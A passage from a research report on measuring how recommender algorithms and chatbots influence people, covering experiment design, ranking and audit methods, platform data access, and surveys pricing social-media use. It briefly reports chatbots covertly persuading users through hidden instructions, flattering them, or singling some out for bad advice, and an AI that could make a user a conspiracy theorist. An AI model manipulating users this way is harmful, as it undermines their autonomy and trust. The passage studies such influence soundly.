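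Length and timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The median covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the median open one. People also took the survey immediately after the open conversation, whereas a covert remark might be weeks old. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject within a day of the survey, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations. This comparison is only suggestive, because the team chose it afterwards and people's own behaviour determined who was in it. The contrast between 1 point and 21 is a good guide to what a restrained hidden instruction would achieve in ordinary use, but it is poor evidence about whether hidden arguments are less effective than open ones of the same length and age.

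Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery need the same caution, because every participant in their live chat had to discuss a conflict. To estimate the harm from a real chatbot, an assessor also needs to know how often its users ask about their conflicts.

### Choices that prevent faults

1. Start with people who have not used the system. Otherwise its past effects are present in both groups and cancel out. A new feature, or a country that the system has not reached yet, gives the best chance of finding such people. On an established platform, record what each participant used before and analyse the groups separately.

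2. Match the duration to the way the effect would arise. Half an hour may be enough to learn whether a video persuades people, but choosing new accounts to follow takes weeks. Short surveys along the way help to show whether an effect is still growing. Velez and colleagues ran seven during the treatment and saw no clear growth.

3. Choose the sample size for the smallest effect that would matter. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 ÷ d² people to detect a difference of d standard deviations reliably. For 0.12 that means about 1,100 people per group, and for 0.034 almost 14,000. Asking about the outcome before the treatment reduces these numbers. Velez and colleagues just managed to detect their covert effect with 2,566 respondents because they had six earlier measurements of each person's view. No sample of separate individuals, however large, will reveal effects on the people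 around them.

4. Check which version people really used. On X, 85% of participants said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension confirmed compliance for 89% of those who ran it. The main analysis should still compare people by the feed they were assigned. Dropping those who disobeyed would bring back self-selection, because they may differ from the rest.

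5. Count who leaves each group. If a feed drives away the people it upsets most, those who remain will make it look harmless. About 22% of participants dropped out of the X experiment, at almost the same rate under both feeds. Gauthier and colleagues also calculated Lee bounds, which remove the highest or the lowest scores from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost an equal share, and their conclusions held. Yu and colleagues analysed only 1,188 of their 2,142 recruits, partly because they left out people who had watched few videos. A rule like that can bias the result if the treatment changes how much people watch, though they found no sign that it had.

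6. Register the outcomes, and the way to calculate them, before seeing the data. This prevents researchers from picking whichever result looks best. Velez and colleagues registered their index of opinion, but not how they would turn answers on a five-point scale into support or opposition. The figures of 1 and 21 points therefore depend on a cut-off chosen later, while those in standard deviations do not. The paper lists this among six departures from the plan, so readers can judge each one.

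7. Measure again after the treatment ends. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment, which is too soon to tell whether the warmth lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, and so they never learned whether the 21 points lasted either. In an earlier test on the same service, a chatbot that praised social media had moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later 0.10 remained. On X, the most useful follow-up would move half of the newly exposed users back to the chronological feed and survey everyone again some months later.

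## Measuring a platform's influence from outside

Regulators and academics usually have to study a platform without controlling its algorithm, and often without seeing what it recommended to whom. They can still run randomised experiments on volunteers, measure how much a change of layout affects people's clicks, look in public ratings for signs that tastes have become harder to change, or compare the feeds that invented users would get.

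### Performative power

Performative power is the largest average change in a population that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as follows:

P = the largest value, over all actions f in F, of (1/|U|) × sum over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- U is the set of people under study, and |U| is how many there are.
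- F is the set of actions the firm could take at a given moment, such as launching a different ranking policy.
- z(u) is what the investigator records about person u now, for example weekly minutes spent on one kind of video. z_f(u) is what the record would be if the firm took action f.
- dist is a measure of the distance between the two records. For minutes, it is the absolute difference.
- E is the expected value, which averages over chance, since nobody watches exactly the same amount every week.

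Suppose a new ranking policy would change three users' weekly viewing by 10, 0 and 20 minutes, an average of 10. If the firm could do nothing else, P would be 10. If turning on autoplay would change their viewing by 30, 15 and 15 minutes, an average of 20, P would be at least 20. Measuring one action therefore gives a lower bound on P, because the firm may have a stronger action that nobody has tried.

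An experiment may also understate the effect of the action it tests. Suppose one person's minutes rise by 10, another's fall by 20 and a third's stay the same. The changes average 10 minutes in size, but an experiment can't measure them individually, because nobody can observe the same person in the same week under both policies. Experiments compare group averages, and here the average falls by only 3.3 minutes, which is a valid but loose lower bound on the average size of the change.

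Hardt and colleagues proposed performative power as a measure for competition law. Investigators there usually begin by defining a market, which is hard for a platform that serves viewers, creators and advertisers at once. Market share is also a poor guide when accounts are free and many of them are inactive. Performative power can be measured without defining a market or calculating market share. If users have a good alternative that the investigator has overlooked, some will switch to it, and the measured effect will reflect that.

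The result depends on how the investigator defines the terms in the formula. U could be the viewers, or it could be the people who make the videos, and z might then record the length and subject of each video. A figure of "10 minutes" for a platform's performative power is meaningless unless the report also names the people, the actions and the outcome.

### Learning and steering

A platform can improve its predictions by learning what people do or by steering them towards what it predicts. Suppose it predicts whether each of 100 viewers will watch cooking or football tonight. At present 60 choose cooking, so predicting cooking for everyone is wrong 40 times. By learning from each viewer's history, the platform might cut the errors to 25. But if it puts cooking at the top of every screen and 90 viewers then choose it, predicting cooking for everyone is wrong only 10 times.

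The error after launch is the sum of two parts:

error after launch = error on present behaviour + change in error caused by the launch

For the crude prediction, this gives 10 = 40 + (10 − 40). Learning reduces the error on present behaviour, while steering reduces the error through the change that the launch causes. An investigator with the platform's records can separate the two by testing the new model on behaviour from before its launch. A model that does well only on later data has probably steered people.

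Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a system understands its users. A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that when an app reports a road as clear, drivers crowd onto it.

Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can reduce a firm's prediction error by at most 4 × L × P more than learning alone, where L is how sharply the error responds to changes in the data and P is the firm's performative power. A firm with little performative power therefore has little to gain from steering. Outsiders can seldom use this result to show that a firm has little to gain, because that requires an upper limit on P and their measurements give only lower limits.

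### What happens when two items swap places

An item's position on a screen is convenient to study because platforms and researchers have often measured its effect already. Hardt and colleagues propose a design with two slots, in which the investigator estimates how much less often people choose the top item when it swaps places with the one below. The firm could make that swap for everyone by slightly adjusting its scores, so the effect of position is a lower bound on the firm's performative power.

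Extrapolating from one viewer to everyone assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another person chooses. That assumption is plausible for search advertisements, less plausible for videos that friends share, and false for navigation, where each driver's best route depends on where the app sends the others.

Hardt and colleagues applied the design to a study of search advertisements by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), who had compared advertisements with ranking scores close to the cut-off between the first and second slots. Moving from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase over the second slot's click rate of 2.3%.

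In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) then ran their own experiment on Google and Bing, based on the Google Shopping case. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in that case in 2017 because Google had moved rival price-comparison services down its search results and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

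The team asked 85 people to install a browser extension called Powermeter. For each new search, the extension randomly left the results page unchanged, swapped two results, hid boxes and advertisements, or combined these changes. This took about 40 milliseconds, and nothing in the feedback from a trial run suggested that people noticed. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it collected 45,625 usable clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

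| Change on Google | Result that loses clicks | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| *All searches* | | |
| First and second results swap | First | 44% |
| First and third results swap | First | 63% |
| Second and third results swap | Second | 39% |
| *Searches with a shopping box* | | |
| Box added | First | 23% |
| Box and advertisements added | First | 44% |
| Swap with second result, box added | First | 53% |
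| Swap with second result, box and advertisements added | First | 66% |

In the simplest case, moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. The loss looked larger on Bing, but that estimate comes from only about 500 clicks. The extension hid boxes and advertisements but never inserted any, so the figures for adding them compare ordinary pages with pages where they were hidden.

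The estimates for all Google searches are the most reliable, because searches with a shopping box made up only 3.2% of the events, spread over seven arrangements. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. However, the Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places, which suggests that the result isn't peculiar to this group. People also respond to relevance, since Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than other results did when the extension moved them there.

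The websites that lose clicks are content producers, and the harm to them depends on how much they rely on search. In the study's hypothetical example, a shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of these arrive while it ranks first or second. If a layout change would reduce the site's clicks in those positions by about 53%, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visitors.

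### Barrier-to-Exit

Experiments on layout do not show how easily people's tastes can change. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) proposed Barrier-to-Exit, a measure of the effort a user must make to show a recommender that their taste has changed. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied it to Amazon's book ratings. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each period, score the user's revealed preference for a category. Multiply each rating by how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1, and add the results. Two pure thrillers rated 5 and 3, plus a half-thriller rated 4, give 5 + 3 + 2 = 10.
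2. Set an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below the average of the user's recent scores.
3. Find each spell in which the score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. This counts as a change of preference.
4. Add up the scores that fall between the thresholds during that spell. The total is the Barrier-to-Exit.

If the thresholds stay at 12 and 4, a reader whose thriller scores run 14, 9, 7, 6, 3 has a barrier of 9 + 7 + 6 = 22, while one whose scores run 14, 8, 3 has a barrier of 8. The measure counts the longer series of thriller ratings as a greater effort to leave.

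Rystrøm started with about 51 million ratings from about 15 million people between 1998 and 2018, and kept only the people with more than 20 ratings. Only about 51,000 of them, roughly one in 300 of the original raters, changed preference in the required way. They supplied 84,806 barriers in 330 categories. Nobody had labelled how well each book fitted a category, so Rystrøm estimated this from which categories tended to appear together.

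The statistical model was:

log(barrier) = constant + a × years since 1998 + b × log(ratings during the spell) + user's own level + category's own level

The model has to include the number of ratings because active raters build up larger totals whatever their tastes. The last two terms allow for users and categories that have high barriers throughout. The estimate of a was 0.018, with a standard error of 0.001, so barriers grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over 20 years.

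Rystrøm takes this as evidence that it became harder for these readers to change their preferences, but writes that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation. Amazon's recommender relies heavily on browsing and purchases, which are missing from the data, and people who rate many books are unusual customers. The data also include few observations from the early years, so the long-term trend is less certain.

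The measure has deeper problems. No barrier can be calculated for a reader who drops thrillers overnight, because they have no scores between the thresholds. The calculation also leaves out readers who never move away from thrillers, since it includes only people who completed the change. If a recommender made it so hard to move away that its most captive readers never did, they would disappear from the data, and the average barrier might fall. The preference score is also a sum, so someone who just rates fewer books can appear to have lost interest in a category.

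Even a perfect measure would not show that the recommender caused this trend, because Amazon's catalogue and customers changed a great deal in 20 years and the study has no comparison group. If barriers had stayed level in ratings from a bookshop that made no personalised recommendations, that would be evidence that the recommender contributed.

### Comparing the feeds of two invented users

An auditor can test the algorithm more directly by giving it invented users who differ in one respect and comparing the results. Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed such a test for rules that require an algorithm to treat two inputs similarly. For example, a rule might require that the COVID-19 medical advice in a person's feed not depend on whether they lean left or right.

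Two feeds will rarely match item for item, so the auditor has to decide which differences matter. Cen and Shah compare feeds by the decisions they would lead to, such as whether to get vaccinated. They treat two feeds as similar enough if nobody could confidently tell from people's later decisions that the algorithm had received different inputs.

The auditor never sees users' decisions, so the method uses a hypothetical "most gullible user", who draws every conclusion the feed supports and is influenced by nothing else. If the two feeds would leave this user with almost the same beliefs, they should affect more stubborn or sceptical users even less.

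Suppose an auditor compares two feeds of 100 articles each. The articles are scored for how favourable they are to vaccination, and the scores within each feed have a standard deviation of 1. The auditor squares the gap between the feeds' average scores and divides the result by the variance. The platform fails if this gives at least (2 ÷ number of articles per feed) × 3.84, where 3.84 is the standard statistical cut-off that limits false alarms to 5%. The limit here is 0.077, so the platform fails if the gap is 0.28 or more. With 400 articles per feed, it would fail at a gap of 0.14.

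Cen and Shah prove that, as feeds get longer, the chance of failing an algorithm that treats both users alike is no higher than the false-alarm rate the auditor chose. When a single number describes each feed, as here, no other unbiased test catches more violations. The false-alarm rate applies to each pair of users, so an auditor who tests 100 pairs at 5% should expect about five false alarms even if the platform obeys the rule.

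The proof assumes that the algorithm draws each item independently of the others, from a family of distributions that the auditor has specified. Real feeds violate independence when they avoid showing several posts in a row from one source. The auditor must also be able to run the algorithm on any invented user, which normally requires the platform's cooperation or a legal order. The invented users must be realistic. For example, changing a profile's stated politics achieves little if the algorithm can still infer the person's original politics from the newspapers they read.

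Passing the test can also mean less than it seems to. If the articles in each feed were more varied, with a standard deviation of 2, the averages could differ by up to 0.55 and the platform would still pass. Cen and Shah see an advantage in this, because it gives platforms a reason to show people more varied content, sometimes without compromising their other goals. But it also lets the average advice shown to left- and right-leaning users differ by twice as much. An algorithm that pushed everyone towards the same bad advice would pass too, because the two feeds would match.

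Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object that a platform could behave well only while the auditor is testing it. They also argue that the most gullible user may be so unrealistic that an audit based on that user constantly raises false alarms. Their alternative follows many users over time, compares the users' feeds with reference feeds that the platform builds without regard to its commercial interests, and averages the estimated influence on beliefs.

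Averaging makes the audit less sensitive to one extreme case, but it could hide serious harm to a few people. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, for example, a chatbot singled out 2% of simulated users for bad advice. The reference feed is as debatable as the baselines used in forecasting, and here the platform supplies it.

### Access to the platform's data

Most of these methods would work better with the platform's own records, which have become harder to get. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later.

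Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platform data. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. There are now about 25 of them (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), with ChatGPT counted as a search engine.

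Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, in force since 2023, covers data that is already public. Vetted researchers can also request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) groups these risks into illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health. Applicants must disclose their funding and conflicts of interest and explain how they will handle the data, and national regulators oversee the process. The EU adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and the portal for requests opened that October, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026).

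Access to public data has been patchy. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes how most platforms make researchers apply and often sign long contracts. Some platforms refuse access, saying that a project does not exclusively study systemic risks in the EU. Data from official interfaces can differ from what ordinary users see, so an assessor should compare a sample with screens recorded from real users, for instance through a browser extension. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) reports that X gives free access only in the cases the Act specifies, and that researchers must also spend time justifying their work under data-protection law.

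Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions on access to non-public data in late February 2026 and warned that early requests would be slow. *Puppets or partners?* notes that researchers must show that the data they request are necessary, but may not know what the company holds. The rules require inventories of data but do not specify which categories a platform has to provide. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the Act nor the detailed rules define "data", and that companies read it as ready-made sets of aggregated, anonymous numbers. Barrier-to-Exit cannot be calculated from such totals because it requires each person's history.

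Some platforms would prefer that researchers propose hypotheses and let the company test them. Pierri and colleagues cite Meta's collaboration with academics during the 2020 American election as a reason for caution. A later independent analysis found that the resulting research had made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm. Researchers requesting data should therefore ask for a dated log of such changes.

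It should also ask for the results of ranking tests that the company has already run, since these may give more precise estimates of the effect of position than any outsider could produce. A counterfactual audit requires a different kind of access, because an archive of past feeds cannot show what the algorithm would do with an invented user.

None of these measures, even with complete data, shows whether the influence is harmful. Hardt and colleagues call harm and power "two distinct normative concepts" and say that getting from one to the other takes further argument. A search result moved down one place loses about the same share of clicks whether it leads to an honest competitor or a fraudulent shop. A high barrier may mean that a recommender traps readers, or that they were glad to finish a long series of thrillers. Two people may get different health advice for a good reason, such as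 a difference in age.

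## Measuring and pricing the effects on non-users

Most experiments on feeds and chatbots rely on the assumption that each person responds only to their own treatment, not to anyone else's, as *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) spells out. Externalities violate this assumption.

Suppose all 100 students in a year group use a photo app. Each user's posts about parties make every other student feel left out, lowering their mood by 0.1 points on a mood scale, whether or not they have the app. A researcher picks 50 students at random and pays them to quit the app. Every student now has about 50 fewer users around them, so mood rises by about 5 points among both those who quit and those who stayed. The difference between the two groups is roughly zero, so the researcher concludes that the app does no harm. If all 100 had quit, mood would have risen by about 10 points.

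The researcher needed a different quantity:

effect of the app = average outcome if everyone uses it − average outcome if nobody does

An ordinary experiment never observes either situation. It observes one mixed population and compares its two parts.

The missed effect can also be a benefit. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite an American experiment in which Facebook users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The feature led directly to 60,000 extra votes, and to another 280,000 through users' friends. A simple comparison of people who saw the feature with those who didn't would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

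### Randomising whole groups

Researchers can address this by finding groups of people who mainly affect one another, such as schools, towns or clusters of friends, and assigning each group as a whole. In the example, the researcher would remove the app from some year groups and leave it in others. Most of the harm that students do to each other would then stay within their year group and count towards its average.

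*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook tested giving more prominence to job listings that had few applications. The company counted applications to jobs that had no earlier applicants. The change appeared to raise this number by 71.8% when Facebook randomised individual users, but the increase was 49.7% when it randomised whole commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work).

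The first figure was too high because an application counted only if the job had no earlier applicants, and users with the new ranking applied to the neglected jobs first. When users with the old ranking later applied to those jobs, their applications didn't count. The new ranking therefore lowered the control group's score as well as raising the treatment group's.

Randomising by area also let the team measure effects on employers, who can't be sorted into treatment and control when applicants from both groups apply to the same job. The probability that an employer posted another job rose by 17%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 33%.

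That interval is wide because the method uses whole groups, and people in the same group resemble each other, so a hundred classmates provide less information than a hundred strangers. A standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between its members' outcomes. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95. An experiment that needed 1,100 individuals in each condition would then need about 6,500, or about 65 groups.

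Effects also cross group boundaries, since students have friends at other schools. In a second Facebook experiment, on how people reply to Stories (posts that disappear after a day), the company randomised clusters of users who often interacted. Viewers sent about 24% fewer emoji replies with the new design. The people who posted the Stories received only 6.4% fewer, because many of their replies came from outside the cluster. This was still more informative than randomising individuals, which showed no clear change in replies received. Karrer and colleagues expect that many product changes don't need group randomisation, because the interference is too weak to justify the extra noise. Their system runs both kinds of test side by side, and a difference between the results is evidence of interference.

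To include people without accounts, who are missing from Facebook's records, an assessor has to survey everyone in each group.

### Three prices for leaving

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American students to put a price on TikTok or Instagram, rather than taking the apps away from whole universities, which would be difficult. The experiments, described in their 2024 manuscript, took place between July and September 2023. The main samples contained 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram.

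Each user gave three prices for a four-week break:

1. I leave. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account while everyone else keeps theirs?
2. I leave when others have left. How much would you need if the researchers had already asked all participating students at your university to deactivate in return for money?
3. Everyone leaves. How much would you need, or how much would you give up, for all participating students, including you, to deactivate?

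The researchers told students that a computer would draw an offer, and that a selected student would be paid this amount to take a break from the app if it was higher than the price she had named. Under this rule, a student does best by naming the lowest price she would actually accept. Suppose that price is $50 but she asks for $90. If the computer draws $70, she misses a deal that would have left her $20 better off. If she asks for $10 and the computer draws $30, she has to give up the app for less than it is worth to her.

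The third price can be negative. If a student chose the collective break for no payment, the researchers then offered a choice between the break and a sum of money with everyone still on the app. A student who gave up $60 to have the break was in effect paying $60 for it. The researchers said they would pay the other students just enough to accept the break, so that nobody would refuse it out of concern for their classmates.

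These prices correspond to two measures of what a product is worth to someone who uses it. Write "usefulness" for how well off the person is, in dollars:

individual consumer surplus = usefulness of using it while others do − price − usefulness of not using it while others do

product market surplus = usefulness of using it while others do − price − usefulness of a world in which nobody does

We can measure the value of a free app such as TikTok in two ways. The standard measure compares using TikTok with being the only person to leave. The second compares using TikTok with TikTok not existing. If we set the value of a world without TikTok at zero, subtracting the first measure from the second gives the welfare of someone who stays off the app while others use it.

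An average user who quit TikTok while others stayed would be $79 worse off over four weeks than if nobody had the app (−24 − 55 = −79). For Instagram, the loss would be $53 (−6 − 47 = −53).

| | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| I leave | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| I leave when others have left | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Everyone leaves | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Implied position of someone who leaves alone | −$79 | −$53 | −$32 |
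| Would prefer a world without it (all respondents) | 57% | 58% | 5% |
| Would prefer a world without it (users only) | 33% | 57% | 5% |

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, repeat the published prices for the two social apps. An earlier draft, which the Becker Friedman Institute summarised, had different figures for TikTok ($59 and −$28), so an assessor should not mix versions.

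The middle price helps explain why people stay. The next table shows how well off an average TikTok user is in each of four situations, again counting a world without TikTok as zero.

| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| I use it | −$24 | $39 |
| I don't use it | −$79 | $0 |

This student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do. But when all of them use it, each ends up at −$24 instead of zero. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone. On these averages, other people's use also costs each user $63 (from $39 to −$24), so the externality affects users as well as people without an account.

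A company can profit from deepening the trap, since it can raise the first price either by making the app better or by making life without it worse. Bursztyn and colleagues mention, for example, that X hides full threads from people without an account. An assessor who looked only at the first price would record either kind of change as an increase in value.

### How much weight the prices can bear

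The students who didn't use TikTok provide a more direct test, because researchers don't have to infer their position by subtraction. On average they would have paid $65 for others to leave, fairly close to the $79 implied by users' answers, and 83% would have paid something. The average for Instagram non-users, $39, comes from only 25 people.

The average result among users is much clearer for TikTok than for Instagram. The spread of the answers implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$34 to −$14 for TikTok and −$20 to $7 for Instagram. The average Instagram user may therefore be slightly better off because Instagram exists, and the median user put the third price at $10. Users of both platforms disagreed widely. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave, while others would have demanded a large payment.

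The map apps served as a control. Few people feel left out because their friends use Google Maps, so a negative value for maps would have cast doubt on the method. Students placed a positive value on maps when everyone would leave, but it was $32 lower than their price for leaving alone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may dislike large technology companies, or other people's phone use in general. If those motives affect Instagram equally, only $21 of its $53 gap is specific to social media. Subtracting the same $32 leaves $47 of TikTok's $79 gap, but this comparison is looser because TikTok was covered in a separate survey.

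Part of the $32 could also be a real externality of navigation. The experiment can't show whether it is, and it didn't specifically recruit people such as the residents of side streets.

The first and third questions also used different scales. Students couldn't offer to pay to leave the app on their own, since anyone can do that for free, so the researchers recorded a value of −$10 for those who asked for nothing. The third price could go as low as −$210. As a severe test, the researchers assumed that everyone who had asked for nothing valued the app at −$210. This lowered the first price to $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. The implied positions then shrink to −$62 and −$25. They remain negative, but their size is uncertain, especially for Instagram.

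Students also chose whether to take part. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to a possible break. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Those who refused probably value the app more, so the average for all students is likely less negative than the published average.

The mass deactivation was also unlikely to happen. The researchers promised it at any university where they recruited two thirds of the students, but the survey company's panel covered only about 7% of undergraduates at the sampled universities. No university reached the target, and the researchers concede that their approach may come close to deception. Students in the Instagram survey thought, on average, that the deactivation had a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely gave values that were no less negative.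 The answers are therefore harder to dismiss as careless replies to an impossible offer, but nobody has compared them with how students feel after a real collective break.

The prices cover only four weeks. A student may want a month's rest without wanting the app abolished, which could be why 60% of TikTok users would have paid for the break but only 33% preferred a world without TikTok. The prices also apply to the whole product, including messages from friends, so they don't show how much harm comes from the ranking policy. Researchers could price that harm by asking the same three questions about switching to a chronological feed, first for one student and then for the whole campus.

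### When everybody really might leave

In January 2025, a law was about to ban TikTok in the United States, so its American users faced a collective exit that didn't depend on a researcher's promise. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 900 users aged 18 to 27 less than two weeks before the deadline. It asked each person how much they would need to be paid to give up one other app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat) if TikTok continued, if they alone left TikTok, and if the ban removed everyone.

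The share of respondents who would value Instagram more exceeded the share who would value it less by 13.9 percentage points if they alone left TikTok, and by 48.1 points if TikTok were banned for everyone. Snapchat was a substitute for TikTok only if everyone left, with a gap of 14.8 points. The main reason seems to be that friends would move to Snapchat too.

The survey measured demand for other apps, not whether people would be happier without TikTok. It does show that researchers can be wrong about what happens when everyone leaves if they rely on an experiment in which one person leaves. It also points to a problem with the idea of "a world without TikTok", because the fear of missing out may simply move to the next app. In a challenge at the University of Chicago, more than 800 undergraduates agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they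 cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. The challenge had no randomised control group, so some of that increase may have had other causes. Two of the researchers hold shares in Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media and supplied data for the study.

Standard valuations look very different. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,923 American users and found that the average person would need between $78 and $101 to give up one of four platforms for a month, with Instagram at $91. Each person priced leaving while others stayed, so the figures estimate individual consumer surplus. They help predict who would accept an offer to leave, but as estimates of what a platform adds to society, they count any fear of being left out as a benefit. An assessor can't correct the $91 by subtracting the students'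 $53, because the samples and methods differ.

### The harm people do to themselves

Blocking the app on one student's phone alone would make her worse off if she would leave only if her friends left too, but it might be just what a student wants if he keeps promising himself five more minutes.

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) summarise their 2020 experiment on the second problem, published in 2022. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment randomised individuals, which is enough to measure an internality.

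One treatment tested whether use of the apps was habit-forming. For three weeks, participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If earlier use had no effect on later use, that difference should have disappeared when the payments ended.

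The other treatment tested self-control by letting participants set a daily limit for each app, effective the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they expected to follow their own plans without it.

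Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use these apps 31% less on average, or 48 fewer minutes a day. This is about twice the drop that the limits produced, so an assessor who cites 31% is relying on the model as well as the experiment. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

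Participants joined through Facebook advertisements during the first year of the pandemic, and the six apps didn't include TikTok. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate. The 2026 summary repeats the original 31% and reports no replication with newer apps. Paying people to cut down had improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a later experiment that came closer to testing this effect, leaving Facebook or Instagram for five weeks longer than others did improved well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations.

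The modelled loss from overuse is $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $6 over four. The $6 covers only the excess minutes, while the $79 social cost of leaving TikTok compares two situations for a person who doesn't use the app at all. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that self-control matters far less than the social cost.

The two problems also overlap. When users who preferred a world without TikTok explained why they still used it, 40% mentioned a fear of missing out and 33% mentioned addiction. For Instagram, the figures were 76% and 11%. One person's overuse may also draw in friends and strengthen their habits. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this effect.

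The overlap matters to anyone who wants to base a tax on these values. A TikTok user's −$24 may already include relief at being made to stop, so adding the $6 could count some of the same harm twice. The $65 that non-users would pay includes no overuse of their own, so an assessor can list it separately.

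## Deciding which preference changes count as harm

The students who put a price on TikTok relied on their tastes at the time, some of which TikTok may have given them. A change of taste may be a loss by their old preferences and a gain by their new ones, so an assessor needs another way to decide whether it is a harm.

### Jazz and outrage

Ruth and Owen both read novels in the evening, and they install the same video app. The feed shows Ruth a clip of a jazz pianist and Owen a furious political argument. Each watches to the end, so the feed shows them more of the same. A year later, both spend an hour a night on the app, Ruth watching jazz and Owen watching angry political arguments, and each prefers this to reading.

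Suppose an hour with a novel is worth 3 to both Ruth and Owen, before and after they installed the app. An hour of the new videos would have been worth 1 to them before and is worth 5 now. Each therefore loses 2 an evening by their old preferences and gains 2 by their new ones. Most people would be glad for Ruth and worried about Owen, even though their numbers are the same.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why more precise numbers would not help. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he doesn't want beforehand but would approve of afterwards. They show that the influence can look desirable when the same mathematics is applied to a different story. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no single way of running the system is best by every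 set of preferences the person could come to have. Ruth and Owen are both in that situation, so the assessor needs a standard that doesn't come from the numbers.

### Old preferences and the path not taken

The simplest standard is what the person wanted before the system affected them. It works for Owen, who would have turned down a year of anger, and it gives a company no credit for satisfaction it produced by changing the customer's preferences. But it also counts Ruth's taste for jazz as a loss, along with much of education, since students often come to value a subject only by studying it. Carroll and colleagues, who used initial preferences as one baseline in their forecasting method, concede that nobody wants a system that actively keeps preferences static. Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, describes two errors: causing illegitimate changes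 in people's values and preventing legitimate ones. An assessor who relies only on old preferences will often make the second error.

It may be fairer to compare Owen with the person he would have become without the feed. If his whole town has grown angrier, the feed caused only part of his anger. Forecasters approximate this no-feed baseline with a random feed.

This test relies too heavily on what would have happened anyway. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone's existing path includes addiction, discrimination or violence. An app that steers a user away from a gambling problem fails the test because it changes what that user would otherwise have wanted, even though that is its purpose. Ruth's interest in jazz also fails, because without the feed she would still be reading novels.

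### Preferences on reflection

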